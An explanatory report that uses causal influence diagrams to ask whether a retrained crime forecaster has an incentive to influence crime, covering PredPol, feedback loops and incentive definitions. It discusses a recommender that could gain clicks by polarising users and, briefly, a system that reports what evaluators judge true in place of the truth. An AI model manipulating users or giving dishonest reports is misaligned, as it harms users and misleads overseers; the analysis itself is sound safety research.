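# Does a retrained crime-forecasting system have an incentive to influence crime? An analysis with causal influence diagrams

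## What is a retrained crime-forecasting pipeline, and what would it mean for it to have an incentive?

A crime-forecasting system is software that estimates where and when offences are likely, usually from past police records, so that a police force can decide where to send its officers. It is one form of predictive policing, which also includes forecasts of who may offend or become a victim. Forecasts of places were the first to attract wide attention. In the talk that opens the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), Andrew Ferguson of American University's law school dates the idea of predicting crime "hot spots" by algorithm to around 2009. He reports that many of the early programmes have since ended or changed their design, but that police forces now commonly have predictive analytics built into their everyday systems.

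A retrained crime-forecasting system makes repeated forecasts. In a 2013 guide for police departments, the US research organisation RAND describes a cycle of four steps: data collection, analysis, police operations and criminal response. Police act on the forecast and arrest some offenders, while others give up, move elsewhere or change their methods, so the data behind the forecast go out of date. The force then collects new data and the cycle starts again. In this report, the pipeline is this repeating sequence of forecast, patrol, crime, recording and retraining, and the forecaster is the statistical model inside it.

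A pipeline like this can change how much crime there is, which is why police forces buy the software. Whether the forecaster has an incentive to change crime is a separate question, which depends on how people train and evaluate it.

### One turn of the cycle

PredPol, a commercial system that police in Los Angeles and other US cities have used, is a good concrete example because its founders published the method. *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) tested the algorithm in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department and two in Kent, England. Two of the researchers co-founded PredPol and five hold stock in it, which is a reason for some caution about their results on crime reduction, and less about their description of the software.

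In Los Angeles, the cycle began when a crime report entered the police records database. Once an hour, the software copied new reports (date, time, type of crime, address) to a server and placed each one on a map divided into boxes of 150 by 150 metres. At 4 a.m. every day, it re-estimated the model's parameters from the previous 365 days of records, computed a rate for each box and ranked the boxes. The top 20 in each division went onto a map for the coming shift, and officers received a printout at roll call. They were told to use spare time to "get in the box" and police what they saw there, with no prescribed tactics. Some of the offences that then occurred entered the database, and at 4 a.m. the next day the software re-estimated the parameters from a 365-day window that had moved forward by one day.

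The 20 boxes covered between 0.38 and 1.32 percent of each division's land. Although the system was retrained daily, its map changed slowly. In the Southwest division, on average 97 percent of the boxes on one day's map reappeared on the next day's, and 62 percent were still there after thirty days, so the same few blocks can stay on the patrol list for weeks.

The ranking comes from a formula of the kind seismologists use for aftershocks. The rate of incidents in box $n$ at time $t$ is

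$$\lambda_n(t) = \mu_n + \sum_{t_i^n < t} \theta\,\omega\, e^{-\omega\,(t - t_i^n)}$$

The first term, $\mu_n$, is a background rate that stays constant over time and is high in boxes with many records from the past year. The sum runs over every past incident in the box, where $t_i^n$ is the time of the $i$-th incident. Each incident raises the rate by $\theta\omega$, and this increase then decays exponentially. Mohler, Raje and colleagues, in *A penalized likelihood method for balancing accuracy and fairness in predictive policing*, interpret $\theta$ as the average number of further incidents that one incident triggers, and $1/\omega$ as the average wait before a triggered incident.

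As a made-up example, suppose a box has a background rate of 0.02 incidents a day, $\theta$ is 0.3 and $1/\omega$ is ten days. One incident yesterday raises the rate to about 0.047, more than double the background rate, and could easily push the box into the top 20. If the incident had happened ten days ago, the rate would be 0.031, and after thirty days it would be barely more than 0.02.

The formula has no term for patrols. In the model, a chain of aftershocks dies out by itself as long as $\theta$ is below 1. Police can also end a chain by stepping in, but Mohler and colleagues remark that this is "unaccounted for by the model" and suggest that later versions include patrol times and locations. A forecaster that doesn't represent patrols could still have an incentive that works through them. If someone tried many versions of the formula and kept whichever did best in the field, that version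 might have succeeded because of where it sent the police, even without a patrol term.

### What gets into the log

Each time $t_i^n$ comes from a police record, so a burglary that nobody reports and no officer discovers adds nothing to $\lambda_n$. We therefore have to distinguish true crime, the offences that occur, from recorded crime, the offences that enter police data. The log is the accumulated file of recorded crime, and the forecaster trains only on it.

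The gap between crimes committed and crimes reported to police is large. *When Crime Statistics Diverge* (Lauritsen and Lopez, 2025) describes the two main measures of crime in the United States. One tracks offences reported to law enforcement, and the other, the National Crime Victimization Survey (NCVS), asks households about offences whether or not they told the police. According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS*, victims or others reported almost half of all violent victimisations to police. They reported 73 percent of robberies, 69 percent of aggravated assaults, 40 percent of simple assaults and 24 percent of rapes or sexual assaults. The Los Angeles trials dealt with burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which Mohler and colleagues say are also underreported, though they give no rate.

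Underreporting distorts the ranking mainly when it is uneven. If every neighbourhood reported the same share of its crime, all the boxes would lose roughly the same fraction of their rate and the order would hardly change. But the shares above differ by a factor of three between types of crime, and Ferguson notes in the National Academies volume that some groups are more likely to report crimes than others. A box can rank high because it has more crime or because its residents call the police more often, and the two cases look the same in the log.

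Records also differ in how they arise. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, separate reported incidents, which residents bring to the police, from discovered incidents, which officers observe themselves while on patrol. In their model a neighbourhood $A$ that receives a patrol contributes data at the rate

$$w_d\, d_A + w_r\, r_A$$

where $d_A$ is the rate at which officers in $A$ discover incidents, $r_A$ is the rate at which residents report them, and the weights $w_d$ and $w_r$ add up to one. On a day without a patrol the first term drops out and only $w_r r_A$ remains. Discovered incidents thus depend directly on where the forecaster sent the police. With enough of them in the data, patrols can return to one neighbourhood over and over regardless of its true crime rate, the runaway feedback of the title. Ensign and colleagues conclude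 that PredPol in essence predicts where incidents will be reported or discovered, which is not the same as where crime will happen.

It is less clear how many discovered incidents enter a real log. Ensign and colleagues take PredPol's data to include both reported and discovered incidents. Ferguson describes an early tool, inspired by seismology, that used incident calls and calls for service but no arrest data. He does not name the tool in the published summary, but its boxes were 500 feet wide, almost exactly the 150 metres that PredPol uses, so it may be PredPol. The number of discovered incidents probably depends more on the type of crime than on the software. A stolen car usually enters the log because its owner calls the police, and a street drug sale because an officer sees it.

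Leaving out arrest data removes only one of the ways patrols affect the log. Patrols can also affect reported incidents by changing the true amount of crime. If a police car outside a row of houses deters a burglar, there is one fewer burglary and so one fewer phone call.

### What training minimises

Training a model means choosing its parameters so that a number called the loss comes out as small as possible on data already in hand. For a forecaster of this type the loss is the negative of the log-likelihood, which measures how probable the model makes the incidents that are in the log. In the notation of Mohler and colleagues' paper on fairness, training maximises

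$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \lambda_{g_i}(t_i) \;-\; \sum_{g \in G} \int_0^T \lambda_g(t)\, dt$$

where $N$ is the number of recorded incidents, $g_i$ is the box in which incident $i$ occurred, $G$ is the set of all boxes and $T$ is the length of the time window. The first sum grows when the model assigns a high rate to the places and times at which the log has an incident. The second part subtracts the total number of incidents the model expects over the whole map and the whole window, so a model cannot do well by forecasting high rates everywhere.

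The software in the Los Angeles trials searched for the best parameters by repeating two steps until the values settled. It first estimated the probability that each incident belonged to the background and the probability that it was an aftershock of each earlier incident in the box. It then recomputed $\mu$, $\theta$ and $\omega$ from those probabilities.

Every incident in $L$ comes from a window that has already closed, so the procedure's choice of parameters cannot change the past 365 days of records. Developers score a forecaster on the log when they measure its fit to records that existed before anyone used the forecast. Mohler and colleagues did this with their test data in Indianapolis. They fitted the model on incidents from 2012 and checked it against incidents from 2013, all of which had already happened, so the forecasts could not have altered the records.

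The alternative is to score the forecaster live, on records made after its forecasts have directed patrols. In the Southwest division during the Los Angeles trials, for example, 4.7 percent of crimes fell inside the algorithm's boxes on days when officers did not receive its map, and 3.9 percent on days when they did. Mohler and colleagues expected a drop, since patrols should suppress some crime in the boxes, but the figures rest on 46 and 38 crimes respectively, so chance could easily account for the gap. Unlike the first figure, the second is a score on records that the forecast helped produce. Nobody in the trials used that score to choose the model's parameters, but a vendor or a police force could.

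The choice of loss is separate from the choice between scoring on the log and scoring on live records. Mohler and colleagues suggest that a later system might drop likelihood and directly maximise the percentage of crime that falls in the flagged boxes. If that percentage were computed on last year's records, the system would still be scored on the log.

Daily retraining makes the distinction harder to keep in mind. Tuesday's fit uses records made after Monday's patrols, so the earlier forecasts of a system in use affect much of the data in its log. But at 4 a.m. on Tuesday, those records are as fixed as any others.

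### Causal graphs, and the question

In a causal graph, each node is a variable, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first directly influences the second. A directed path is a chain of arrows followed in the direction they point. If a directed path leads from X to Y, X is an ancestor of Y and Y is a descendant of X. In the pipeline, arrows run from the forecast to patrols, from patrols to true crime, and from true crime to recorded crime, so recorded crime is a descendant of the forecast. Causal graphs contain no cycles, but they can represent a feedback loop if each variable is dated. For example, Monday's records influence Tuesday's forecast, which influences Tuesday's patrols, and no arrow points back in time.

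An intervention sets a variable from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it, so the variable's descendants may change but its ancestors do not. Interventions therefore distinguish causes from correlations. RAND warns analysts that police tend to work in high-crime areas, but this does not show that police cause high crime. To find out what patrols do, someone has to intervene on them. In the Los Angeles trials, this intervention was a random draw each day that decided whether officers received the algorithm's map or one drawn by a human crime analyst.

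The path from forecast to crime means that a forecaster can influence crime, but not that it has an incentive to. "Incentive" here refers to what people optimise the system for, and implies no feeling, wish or plan in the software. Suppose a box makes the top 20, a patrol car parks there and a burglar goes home. The forecast has lowered crime. If the developers chose the parameters only for their fit to last year's log, the burglar's decision did not affect the score, and the drop in crime is a side effect. But suppose the developers try several sets of parameters on the street and keep whichever scores best on the following month's records. Then a set can score best partly because the patrols it caused made those records easier to match.

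A causal influence diagram makes this reasoning exact. It is a causal graph in which one node is a decision and another is the score that the decision-maker is trying to raise. Researchers have proved theorems for determining from the arrows which incentives are possible. No published paper appears to include such a diagram for crime forecasting, so its implications for this pipeline have to be worked out from the general theorems. The forecaster has no incentive to influence future crime if its developers score it on the log, but it can have one if they score it live.

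## How does an influence diagram separate an incentive from a side effect?

Analysts have traditionally used influence diagrams to help people make better decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead uses them to study a system trained to maximise a score. The diagram shows which variables an optimal version of that system would respond to, and which variables it could change to affect its score. Any other change the system causes is a side effect.

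### The diagram and the numbers behind it

In a causal influence diagram, the decision-maker's score can be the sum of several utility nodes, which have no outgoing arrows. A decision's parents, the nodes with an arrow directly into it, are the variables the decision-maker observes before choosing.

Everitt and colleagues use two invented examples. In one, a university uses a model to predict applicants' grades. Race influences which high school a student attends, the high school influences the quality of their education, and their education influences their university grade. The decision is the predicted grade, and the model observes the student's high school and gender. The utility is accuracy, which depends on the actual grade and the predicted grade. Gender influences only the prediction.

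In the other example, a recommender system chooses which posts to show a user, and its utility is the number of clicks. It observes a model of the user's original opinions. The posts influence clicks directly, since some posts attract more clicks than others. They also influence clicks indirectly, by changing the user's opinions, which affect what the user likes to click on. The designers want the system to get clicks, but not by polarising people.

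The arrows don't show how strongly one variable influences another. A structural causal influence model adds the numbers. Every node $V$ except the decision gets a function

$$V = f^V(\mathrm{Pa}^V, \varepsilon^V)$$

where $\mathrm{Pa}^V$ are the parents of $V$ and $\varepsilon^V$ is a noise term for everything the diagram leaves out. The noise terms are independent of each other and have a known probability distribution. A student's grade, for example, is some function of education plus luck on the day.

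The decision has no function that sets its value until we choose a policy $\pi$, a rule that turns observations into a decision. The model is then an ordinary causal model, and we can compute its expected utility $\mathbb{E}_\pi[U]$, where $U$ is the sum of all the utility nodes. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected utility. The definitions below concern optimal policies, so they describe the behaviour that training pushes towards, but a poorly trained system may behave differently.

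A diagram admits an incentive if some choice of functions and noise consistent with its arrows produces it. Everitt and colleagues prove their theorems for diagrams with one decision. A single decision is enough to represent supervised learning, in which a model learns to match known answers, as a crime forecaster does.

### Value of information

A variable has value of information if the decision-maker would gain from observing it before deciding. Let $\mathcal{M}_{X \to D}$ be the model in which the decision-maker observes $X$, and $\mathcal{M}_{X \not\to D}$ the same model without that observation. Then $X$ has value of information if

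$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi[U] \text{ in } \mathcal{M}_{X \to D} \;>\; \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi[U] \text{ in } \mathcal{M}_{X \not\to D}$$

Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, gives the example of a player who earns one point for correctly guessing how a fair coin has landed. A player who can't see the coin can expect at most 0.5 points, and one who sees it always earns 1, so the value of information is 0.5.

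To find out from the arrows alone whether a variable can have value of information, one has to know how information moves through a causal graph. Influence only runs along the arrows, but information can also run against them, as when wet ground is evidence of rain. The rule for this is d-separation. Take two variables and a set $Z$ of variables whose values are already known, and look at every path between the two, ignoring the direction of the arrows. The set $Z$ blocks a path in either of these cases:

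- The path contains a chain $A \to W \to B$ or a fork $A \leftarrow W \to B$, and $W$ is in $Z$.
- The path contains a collider $A \to W \leftarrow B$, and neither $W$ nor any descendant of $W$ is in $Z$.

Colliders work the opposite way to chains and forks. Two unrelated causes become informative about each other once their common effect is known. If the grass is wet and the sprinkler was off, it has probably rained. When $Z$ blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, so they are independent given $Z$ whatever the functions are.

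The test for value of information is to add an arrow from $X$ to the decision $D$, if the diagram doesn't already have one, and check whether $X$ is still connected to the utilities downstream of $D$ (written $U^D$) when the decision and its other observations are known:

$$X \not\perp U^D \mid (\mathrm{Pa}^D \cup \{D\}) \setminus \{X\}$$

An observation that passes the test is called requisite. The test applies only to variables that aren't descendants of the decision, because an arrow from a descendant back to the decision would create a cycle.

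In the grade example, gender fails the test because its paths to accuracy are blocked. The first runs through the predicted grade, which is known and blocks it. The second runs from gender to the predicted grade, back to high school, and then through education and grade to accuracy. The predicted grade is a collider on this path, so knowing it lets information through, but high school is a fork that is also known, which blocks the path. High school passes because nothing known lies between it and accuracy on the route through education and grade. Race fails because it affects grades only through high school, which the model already observes.

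### Response incentives

Observing race would not improve the predictor's predictions when it already has the high school, but race still affects them. A student of a different race might have gone to a different school, and the predictor would then have predicted a different grade.

A policy responds to a variable $X$ if setting $X$ to some value $x$ would change the decision for some setting $\varepsilon$ of the noise, that is, if

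$$D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon)$$

where $D_x$ is the decision after the intervention. There is a response incentive on $X$ if every optimal policy responds to it. The word "every" matters here. A predictor could break ties between two equally good predictions according to gender and still be optimal, but another optimal predictor would ignore gender, so there is no response incentive on it.

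The graphical test starts by deleting every arrow into the decision from an observation that isn't requisite. Everitt and colleagues call the result the minimal reduction. The diagram admits a response incentive on $X$ if and only if the minimal reduction has a directed path from $X$ to the decision. In the grade example, the test deletes the arrow from gender but keeps the one from high school, which leaves a path from race through high school to the predicted grade. The diagram therefore admits a response incentive on race. If the decision has no path to any utility, no observation is requisite, so every arrow into the decision is deleted and no response incentive is possible.

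For the university, this is a fairness problem. A policy is counterfactually unfair if changing a sensitive attribute, such as race, would change the decision, and Everitt and colleagues prove that a response incentive on the attribute makes every optimal policy unfair. Their remedy is to stop giving the model the student's high school. This removes the arrow from high school to the prediction, so the diagram no longer admits a response incentive on race. However, it now admits value of information for race, because race would help to predict the grade when the school is unknown. If someone later added a variable that correlated with race, using it could improve the model's predictions.

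### Value of control, and control incentives

A variable has value of control if the decision-maker would gain from being able to set it, whether or not it can. In the formula, $g^X$ is a new rule for $X$, which can use the same parents as the old one:

$$\max_{\pi,\, g^X} \mathbb{E}_\pi[U_{g^X}] \;>\; \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi[U]$$

The diagram admits value of control for $X$ if and only if the minimal reduction has a directed path from $X$ to a utility. Carey's coin has a value of control of 0.5, because a player who can place it heads up will always guess right.

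A decision-maker can also gain by controlling its own sources of information. On the Alignment Forum, Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe a man who reads the weather forecast and then decides whether to water his lawn. He would gain from controlling the weather and from making the forecast more accurate, but not from controlling whether his newspaper arrives, even if he knows whether it has arrived when he decides.

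A variable often has value of control even though the decision-maker can't influence it. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, point out that a chess program would always benefit if its opponent resigned immediately, even when the program can't make that happen. Likewise, the grade predictor would have perfect accuracy if it could give every student the same grade, but its predictions don't influence grades in the diagram.

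An instrumental control incentive, or control incentive for short, excludes such cases because the decision must be able to change the utility by changing the variable. A diagram admits a control incentive on $X$ if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through $X$ to a utility.

Applied to the grade predictor, the four tests give these results, where "yes" means that the diagram admits the incentive:

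| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | no | yes | yes | no |
| High school | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Education | yes | no | yes | no |
| Grade | yes | no | yes | no |
| Gender | no | no | no | no |

In the recommender's diagram, by contrast, a path runs from posts through the user's changed opinions to clicks, so the diagram admits a control incentive on those opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest that emotional users may be easier to predict, so a recommender could get more clicks by first showing posts that provoke strong emotions. The diagram also admits value of control for the user's original opinions, but not a control incentive, because no post can change what someone thought before seeing it.

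Their proposed fix is to train a separate model of the user's preferences and reward the recommender for the clicks that this model predicts. The path through changed opinions then no longer reaches the utility. The recommender still has a control incentive on predicted clicks, so it keeps choosing posts that the user would like. The fix works only if the separate model predicts what the original user would click on, unaffected by any changes of opinion that earlier posts caused.

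### Two copies of the decision

The path test follows from a definition that isolates the decision's effect on utility through $X$. The recommender's posts affect clicks in two ways, and comparing the clicks under two sets of posts would mix the two effects. The definition therefore uses a nested counterfactual, $U_{X_d}$. To compute it, we first run the model with an alternative decision $d$ and record the value of $X$. We then run the model again with the same noise and the actual decision, but force $X$ to the recorded value. The utility in this second run is $U_{X_d}$.

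In their Alignment Forum post, Everitt and colleagues explain this by imagining a world with two copies of the decision. The first copy influences the world only through $X$, and the second influences it in every other way. There is a control incentive on $X$ if changing only the first copy would change the utility. Carey, Langlois and colleagues illustrate the same construction with a lecturer who decides whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects students' test results both directly and through attendance. If the lecture is not online, the nested counterfactual is how students would do without the online lecture but with the attendance that putting it online would have caused.

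In the 2021 definition it isn't stated which alternative decisions $d$ count. The 2020 paper spells this out. There is a control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, there are some observations $\mathrm{pa}^D$ that occur with positive probability, and some alternative decision $d$, such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}^D] \;\neq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathrm{pa}^D]$$

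Some made-up numbers for the recommender illustrate this. Suppose it can show calm posts, which leave opinions unchanged, or polarising posts, which always harden them. The table gives expected clicks per ten posts under three assumptions about users. The last column is for the nested counterfactual, a case that can't happen in reality, in which the user sees polarising posts but has the opinions that calm posts would have left.

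| Effect of hardened opinions on clicks | Calm posts, unchanged opinions | Polarising posts, hardened opinions | Polarising posts, unchanged opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise them | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| No effect | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Lower them | 5 | 6 | 7 |

Polarising posts are optimal in every row, so an optimal recommender always hardens the user's opinions. When hardened opinions raise clicks, removing the change of opinion cuts clicks from 8 to 4, so the recommender has a control incentive. When hardened opinions have no effect on clicks, removing the change leaves clicks at 8, and the change is a side effect of showing polarising posts that the user likes clicking on. The diagram is the same for all three rows, so we can't tell from the arrows alone whether the change of opinion is an incentive or a side effect.

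In the bottom row, clicks would rise from 6 to 7 without the change of opinion. The two sides of the formula differ, so by definition there is a control incentive on opinions, even though hardening them reduces the recommender's clicks. The inequality shows only that the influence affects the score. We need the numbers to tell whether a system gains by pushing a variable up, gains by pushing it down, or loses by moving it at all.

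Carey's thesis defines intent in a way that does separate the top row from the bottom one. What he calls subtractive intent requires that, without its effect on the variable, the optimal policy would do no better than some worse policy. In the top row, polarising posts without the change of opinion get 4 clicks, fewer than the 5 for calm posts, so there is intent to influence opinions. In the bottom row they would get 7, so there is no such intent. But intent has exactly the same graphical test as a control incentive, so telling the rows apart this way also requires the numbers.

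### What a missing path proves

All four tests are sound and complete. A test is sound if, whenever it rules out an incentive, no model that fits the diagram has that incentive. The test for control incentives is sound because a different decision does not change $X$ if no directed path leads from the decision to $X$, and changing $X$ does not change the utility if no directed path leads from $X$ to a utility. In either case, $U_{X_d}$ equals $U$ for any choice of functions and noise.

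A test is complete if, whenever it fails to rule an incentive out, at least one model that fits the diagram has that incentive. No other test that uses only the arrows can then correctly rule out more. To prove that the test for control incentives is complete, Everitt and colleagues take any path from the decision through $X$ to a utility, let the decision be 0 or 1, and have every variable on the path copy the one before it. All other variables are zero. The only optimal policy is to choose 1, which gives a utility of 1. Forcing $X$ to the value it would have had under decision 0 lowers the utility to 0, so there is a control incentive on $X$.

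In practice, a missing path is much stronger evidence than a path that is present. If the diagram is right, a missing path rules out the incentive for every possible set of numbers. A path that is present shows only that some set of numbers would produce the incentive, and the numbers used in the proof are contrived. Carey notes that nobody has yet established how often an incentive exists when the diagram allows one. He thinks a proof might be possible along the lines of a known result about d-separation, that variables which a graph leaves connected are dependent in almost all models. Even such a proof would not show how strong an incentive is.

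The analysis also requires knowing which arrows belong in the diagram. This is easier for the parts that people design, such as what a model observes and how they score it, than for the parts that describe society. The grade example assumes that gender has no effect on grades. If it did, gender could become a requisite observation, and the conclusion about it would change.

Software can check the paths in a large diagram, which is tedious to do by hand. *PyCID* (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) describes a free Python library that takes a list of arrows and the names of the decision and utility nodes, and returns the variables for which the diagram admits each of the four incentives. For the grade predictor, it returned high school, education and grade as the variables with value of information. Deleting the arrow from high school to the prediction removed the response incentives. A user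 who also supplies functions and probabilities can compute optimal policies, expected utilities and the size of a variable's value of information.

Researchers have also built new theory on these diagrams. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) use them to study whether training can make an AI system report honestly on matters its developers can't observe. In one example, a system answers questions about the weather, but its developers have no measurements of sunshine. They can't reward answers according to whether the sun shone, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the utility. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if the feedback during training is always correct. A system that gives the answers its evaluators would judge true can get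 the same score as an honest one.

### Incentives that include side effects

Control incentives exclude side effects by design, but people may care about side effects just as much. Hardening a user's opinions is just as bad for the user when the recommender gains nothing from it. Carey and his co-authors therefore introduced the impact incentive, which covers any change caused by optimal behaviour, whether or not it is useful to the decision-maker.

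Whether something has changed depends on what one compares it with, so the definition needs a baseline policy $\pi'$, such as showing only bland posts. It also needs a measure of distance $\delta$ and a threshold $c$ above zero. There is an impact incentive on a variable $W$ if every optimal policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(W^{\pi}, W^{\pi'})\big] > c$$

where $W^\pi$ is the value that $W$ takes under policy $\pi$. As printed in the thesis, the definition applies only to variables that are not descendants of the decision. This is almost certainly a slip, because no policy could change such a variable, and Carey's own theorem requires the reverse.

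According to that theorem, a diagram admits an impact incentive on $W$ if and only if $W$ and at least one utility are descendants of the decision. $W$ and the utility can lie on separate branches. The decision has to influence some utility because otherwise every policy, including the baseline, would be optimal, and an optimal system might change nothing.

The redesigned recommender's utility is predicted clicks, so no path runs from posts through changed opinions to the score, and the system cannot have a control incentive on opinions. But posts still influence both opinions and predicted clicks, so the diagram allows an impact incentive on opinions. If the posts that the original user would most like to click on are also the most persuasive ones, the redesigned system will keep changing people's opinions. Removing a control incentive takes away one reason for a system to cause harm, but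 it doesn't guarantee that the harm stops.

Designers who want to keep a variable near its baseline can subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the variable moves away. This adds an arrow from the variable to the utility, which creates a control incentive that may not have existed before. The recommender would then score higher by keeping opinions where they were, even when something other than its own posts was changing them. Depending on the variable, this might be a good way to protect users from extremist content, but it could also hold back people who are developing new interests.

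### The same program in two diagrams

Whether an effect counts as a side effect can depend on how someone draws the diagram. Carey gives the example, which he credits to Paul Christiano, of a program that uses Q-learning. The program estimates the expected reward of each action in each situation and picks the action with the highest estimate. Suppose the program's action changes the next state of its surroundings, and this state determines the reward.

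If the utility in the diagram is the reward, a path runs from the action through the next state to the utility, and the diagram admits a control incentive on the next state. If the utility is instead the estimate that the program maximises when it picks an action, the next state is not on a path from the action to the utility, because the estimate depends only on the current state and the action. The program's influence on the next state is then a side effect.

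The program is the same in both diagrams. Its estimates come from past rewards, so its effect on the next state may be equally finely tuned to the reward in both. Carey regards this sensitivity to how the diagram is drawn as an open problem. He hopes that a more basic account of which variables are decisions will reduce it, but expects some of it to remain. For a crime forecaster, the label "side effect" can likewise depend on whether the decision is a single day's forecast or the choice of a model that will make forecasts for months.

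## What does the pipeline look like as an influence diagram?

In the influence diagram, the decision is the risk estimate for each box on the map. The log is the observation, and the policy is the fitted formula that turns the log into risk estimates. Two earlier steps could also be treated as the decision: developers choose a type of model, and the training procedure sets its parameters. But Everitt and colleagues treat the grade predictor's prediction as the decision and training as the search for a good policy, and the same approach works here.

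### One round, arrow by arrow

Suppose the police force makes one forecast per period, such as a day or a week. Let $L_0$ be the log at the start of the first period, $F_1$ the forecast, $P_1$ the patrols, $C_1$ the true crime during the period and $R_1$ the recorded crime. Adding the new records to the log gives $L_1$. Let $N$ be the neighbourhood's lasting crime rate, which stands for everything about a place that keeps its crime high or low for years.

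```
  N -----------------------------+
  |                              v
  +--> L0 --> [F1] --> P1 -----> C1 --> R1 --> L1
                       |                ^
                       +----------------+
```

Square brackets mark the decision. The arrow from $L_0$ to $F_1$ means that the forecaster takes the log as its input. There is no arrow from $N$ to $F_1$ because nobody can measure a neighbourhood's lasting crime rate directly, so the forecaster has to use the log as a proxy. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, draw a similar diagram for a system that recommends how many calories a person should eat. The right recommendation depends on the person's physical activity, but the system receives only a step count.

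The arrow from forecast to patrols represents the dispatch rule, such as the top-20 list in Los Angeles. The policing simulation in *FairSense* (2025) sends extra police to the top 50 locations.

Two arrows lead from patrols, but published models often include only one. The arrow to true crime represents deterrence. *Performative Prediction* (2020), a paper on predictions that change what they predict, briefly notes that forecasts of crime locations influence where police go, and that their presence may deter crime. The arrow to recorded crime represents offences that are recorded only because an officer was there. A causal graph for crime prediction in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) includes this effect. In its example, some neighbourhoods have higher arrest rates because they have more police, and race does not affect how likely people are to break the law. That graph covers a single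 period, so the arrests never feed into a later forecast.

The model by Ensign and colleagues has a feedback loop, but each neighbourhood's crime rate is fixed. As an influence diagram, the model has an arrow from patrols to records but none from patrols to crime, so it can't be used to study whether a forecaster has an incentive to influence crime.

$C_1$ has an arrow to $R_1$ because an offence has to occur before anyone can record it, and $R_1$ has an arrow to $L_1$ because new records enter the log. The figure is missing an arrow from $L_0$ to $L_1$, which is needed because the log keeps most of its old records.

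Forecasting works because of the lasting rate $N$. Its arrow to $L_0$ is shorthand for past crime and past recording, and its arrow to $C_1$ means that places with a lot of crime in the past tend to have a lot again. Without $N$, old records and new crime would be connected only through the forecast, and the forecaster could ignore the log without losing accuracy. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (Creager, Madras and colleagues, 2019) gives a lasting variable the same role in a general model of repeated decisions, where a person's demographic group influences both their circumstances and their treatment at every step.

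Treating $N$ as constant is probably reasonable for a few weeks but doubtful for several years. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulates repeated rounds of forecasting in Baltimore. It limits the length of its simulations because the underlying distribution of crime shifts over longer periods, which makes it hard to tell which changes in fairness come from feedback.

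Each arrow missing from the diagram is also an assumption. Crime in one period has no arrow to crime in the next, although the PredPol formula is based on the assumption that one burglary can trigger others. Patrols in one box have no arrow to crime in another, although Mohler and colleagues note that police activity may also influence suspects and victims in areas that receive no patrols. The forecast influences crime and records only through patrols. It would need a direct arrow to crime if burglars could read the map, and one to records if officers wrote up more of what they saw in a box because it was on the map. Adding any of these arrows would add routes from the forecast to crime or to the records without removing any existing ones.

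### Patrols as a rule

The patrols are an ordinary node in this diagram because police deploy by a fixed rule. The noise term for $P_1$ covers chance variation in how the rule is carried out. In the Los Angeles trials, for example, officers went to the boxes when they had spare time. If a commander instead read the forecast and chose the patrols to meet their own target, $P_1$ would be a second decision with its own utility.

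Whether a node counts as a decision can depend on which other variables are in the graph. *Discovering Agents* (2022) gives a procedure for identifying the decisions in a causal graph and illustrates this dependence with a thermometer. The procedure labels the designer's blueprint as the decision if the graph includes it, and otherwise labels the thermometer itself as a decision aimed at correct readings. Likewise, a diagram that covered a police chief's choice of dispatch rule would have a decision node for that choice. The forecaster's diagram starts after the chief has chosen, and it assumes that the rule stays the same whatever the forecasts turn out to be.

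### Two rounds instead of a cycle

An influence diagram can't contain a cycle, so the feedback loop needs a new, dated copy of the variables for each round. Creager and colleagues do this with a published model of bank lending that originally covered a single loan decision. They add a rule that makes a borrower's credit score after one loan the starting score for the next, so the model can run for any number of steps.

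The table lists every arrow in two rounds of the crime pipeline.

| Node | Meaning | Has arrows from |
|---|---|---|
| $N$ | lasting crime rate | none |
| $L_0$ | log before the first forecast | $N$ |
| $F_1$ | first forecast (the decision) | $L_0$ |
| $P_1$ | patrols in round 1 | $F_1$ |
| $C_1$ | true crime in round 1 | $N$, $P_1$ |
| $R_1$ | recorded crime in round 1 | $P_1$, $C_1$ |
| $L_1$ | log after round 1 | $L_0$, $R_1$ |
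| $F_2$ | second forecast | $L_1$ |
| $P_2$ | patrols in round 2 | $F_2$ |
| $C_2$ | true crime in round 2 | $N$, $P_2$ |
| $R_2$ | recorded crime in round 2 | $P_2$, $C_2$ |

The feedback loop has become a long directed path:

$$F_1 \to P_1 \to C_1 \to R_1 \to L_1 \to F_2 \to P_2 \to C_2$$

Monday's forecast influences Tuesday's crime by changing the records used to compute Tuesday's forecast. A second path runs from $P_1$ to $R_1$ without passing through $C_1$, so the first forecast could influence later crime even if the first patrols deterred nobody. A year of daily retraining would need 365 copies of these variables, but each extra round only repeats the same arrows.

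The second forecast is an ordinary node in this table, even though it comes from the same software as the first. The theorems on incentives cover diagrams with one decision. Everitt and colleagues mention the established method of meeting that condition by giving every later decision a fixed policy. Here the fixed policy is the retraining procedure, which computes $F_2$ from $L_1$ in the same way every time. To study the second forecast instead, we would make $F_2$ the decision and treat everything in the first round as having already happened.

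### Where the utility attaches

The arrows so far describe a city and its police, and they don't depend on how we evaluate the forecaster. We need to add a utility node to analyse incentives, and the main modelling choice is where to attach it.

The utility is the negative of the loss $\ell$, and the two options differ in which records go into it:

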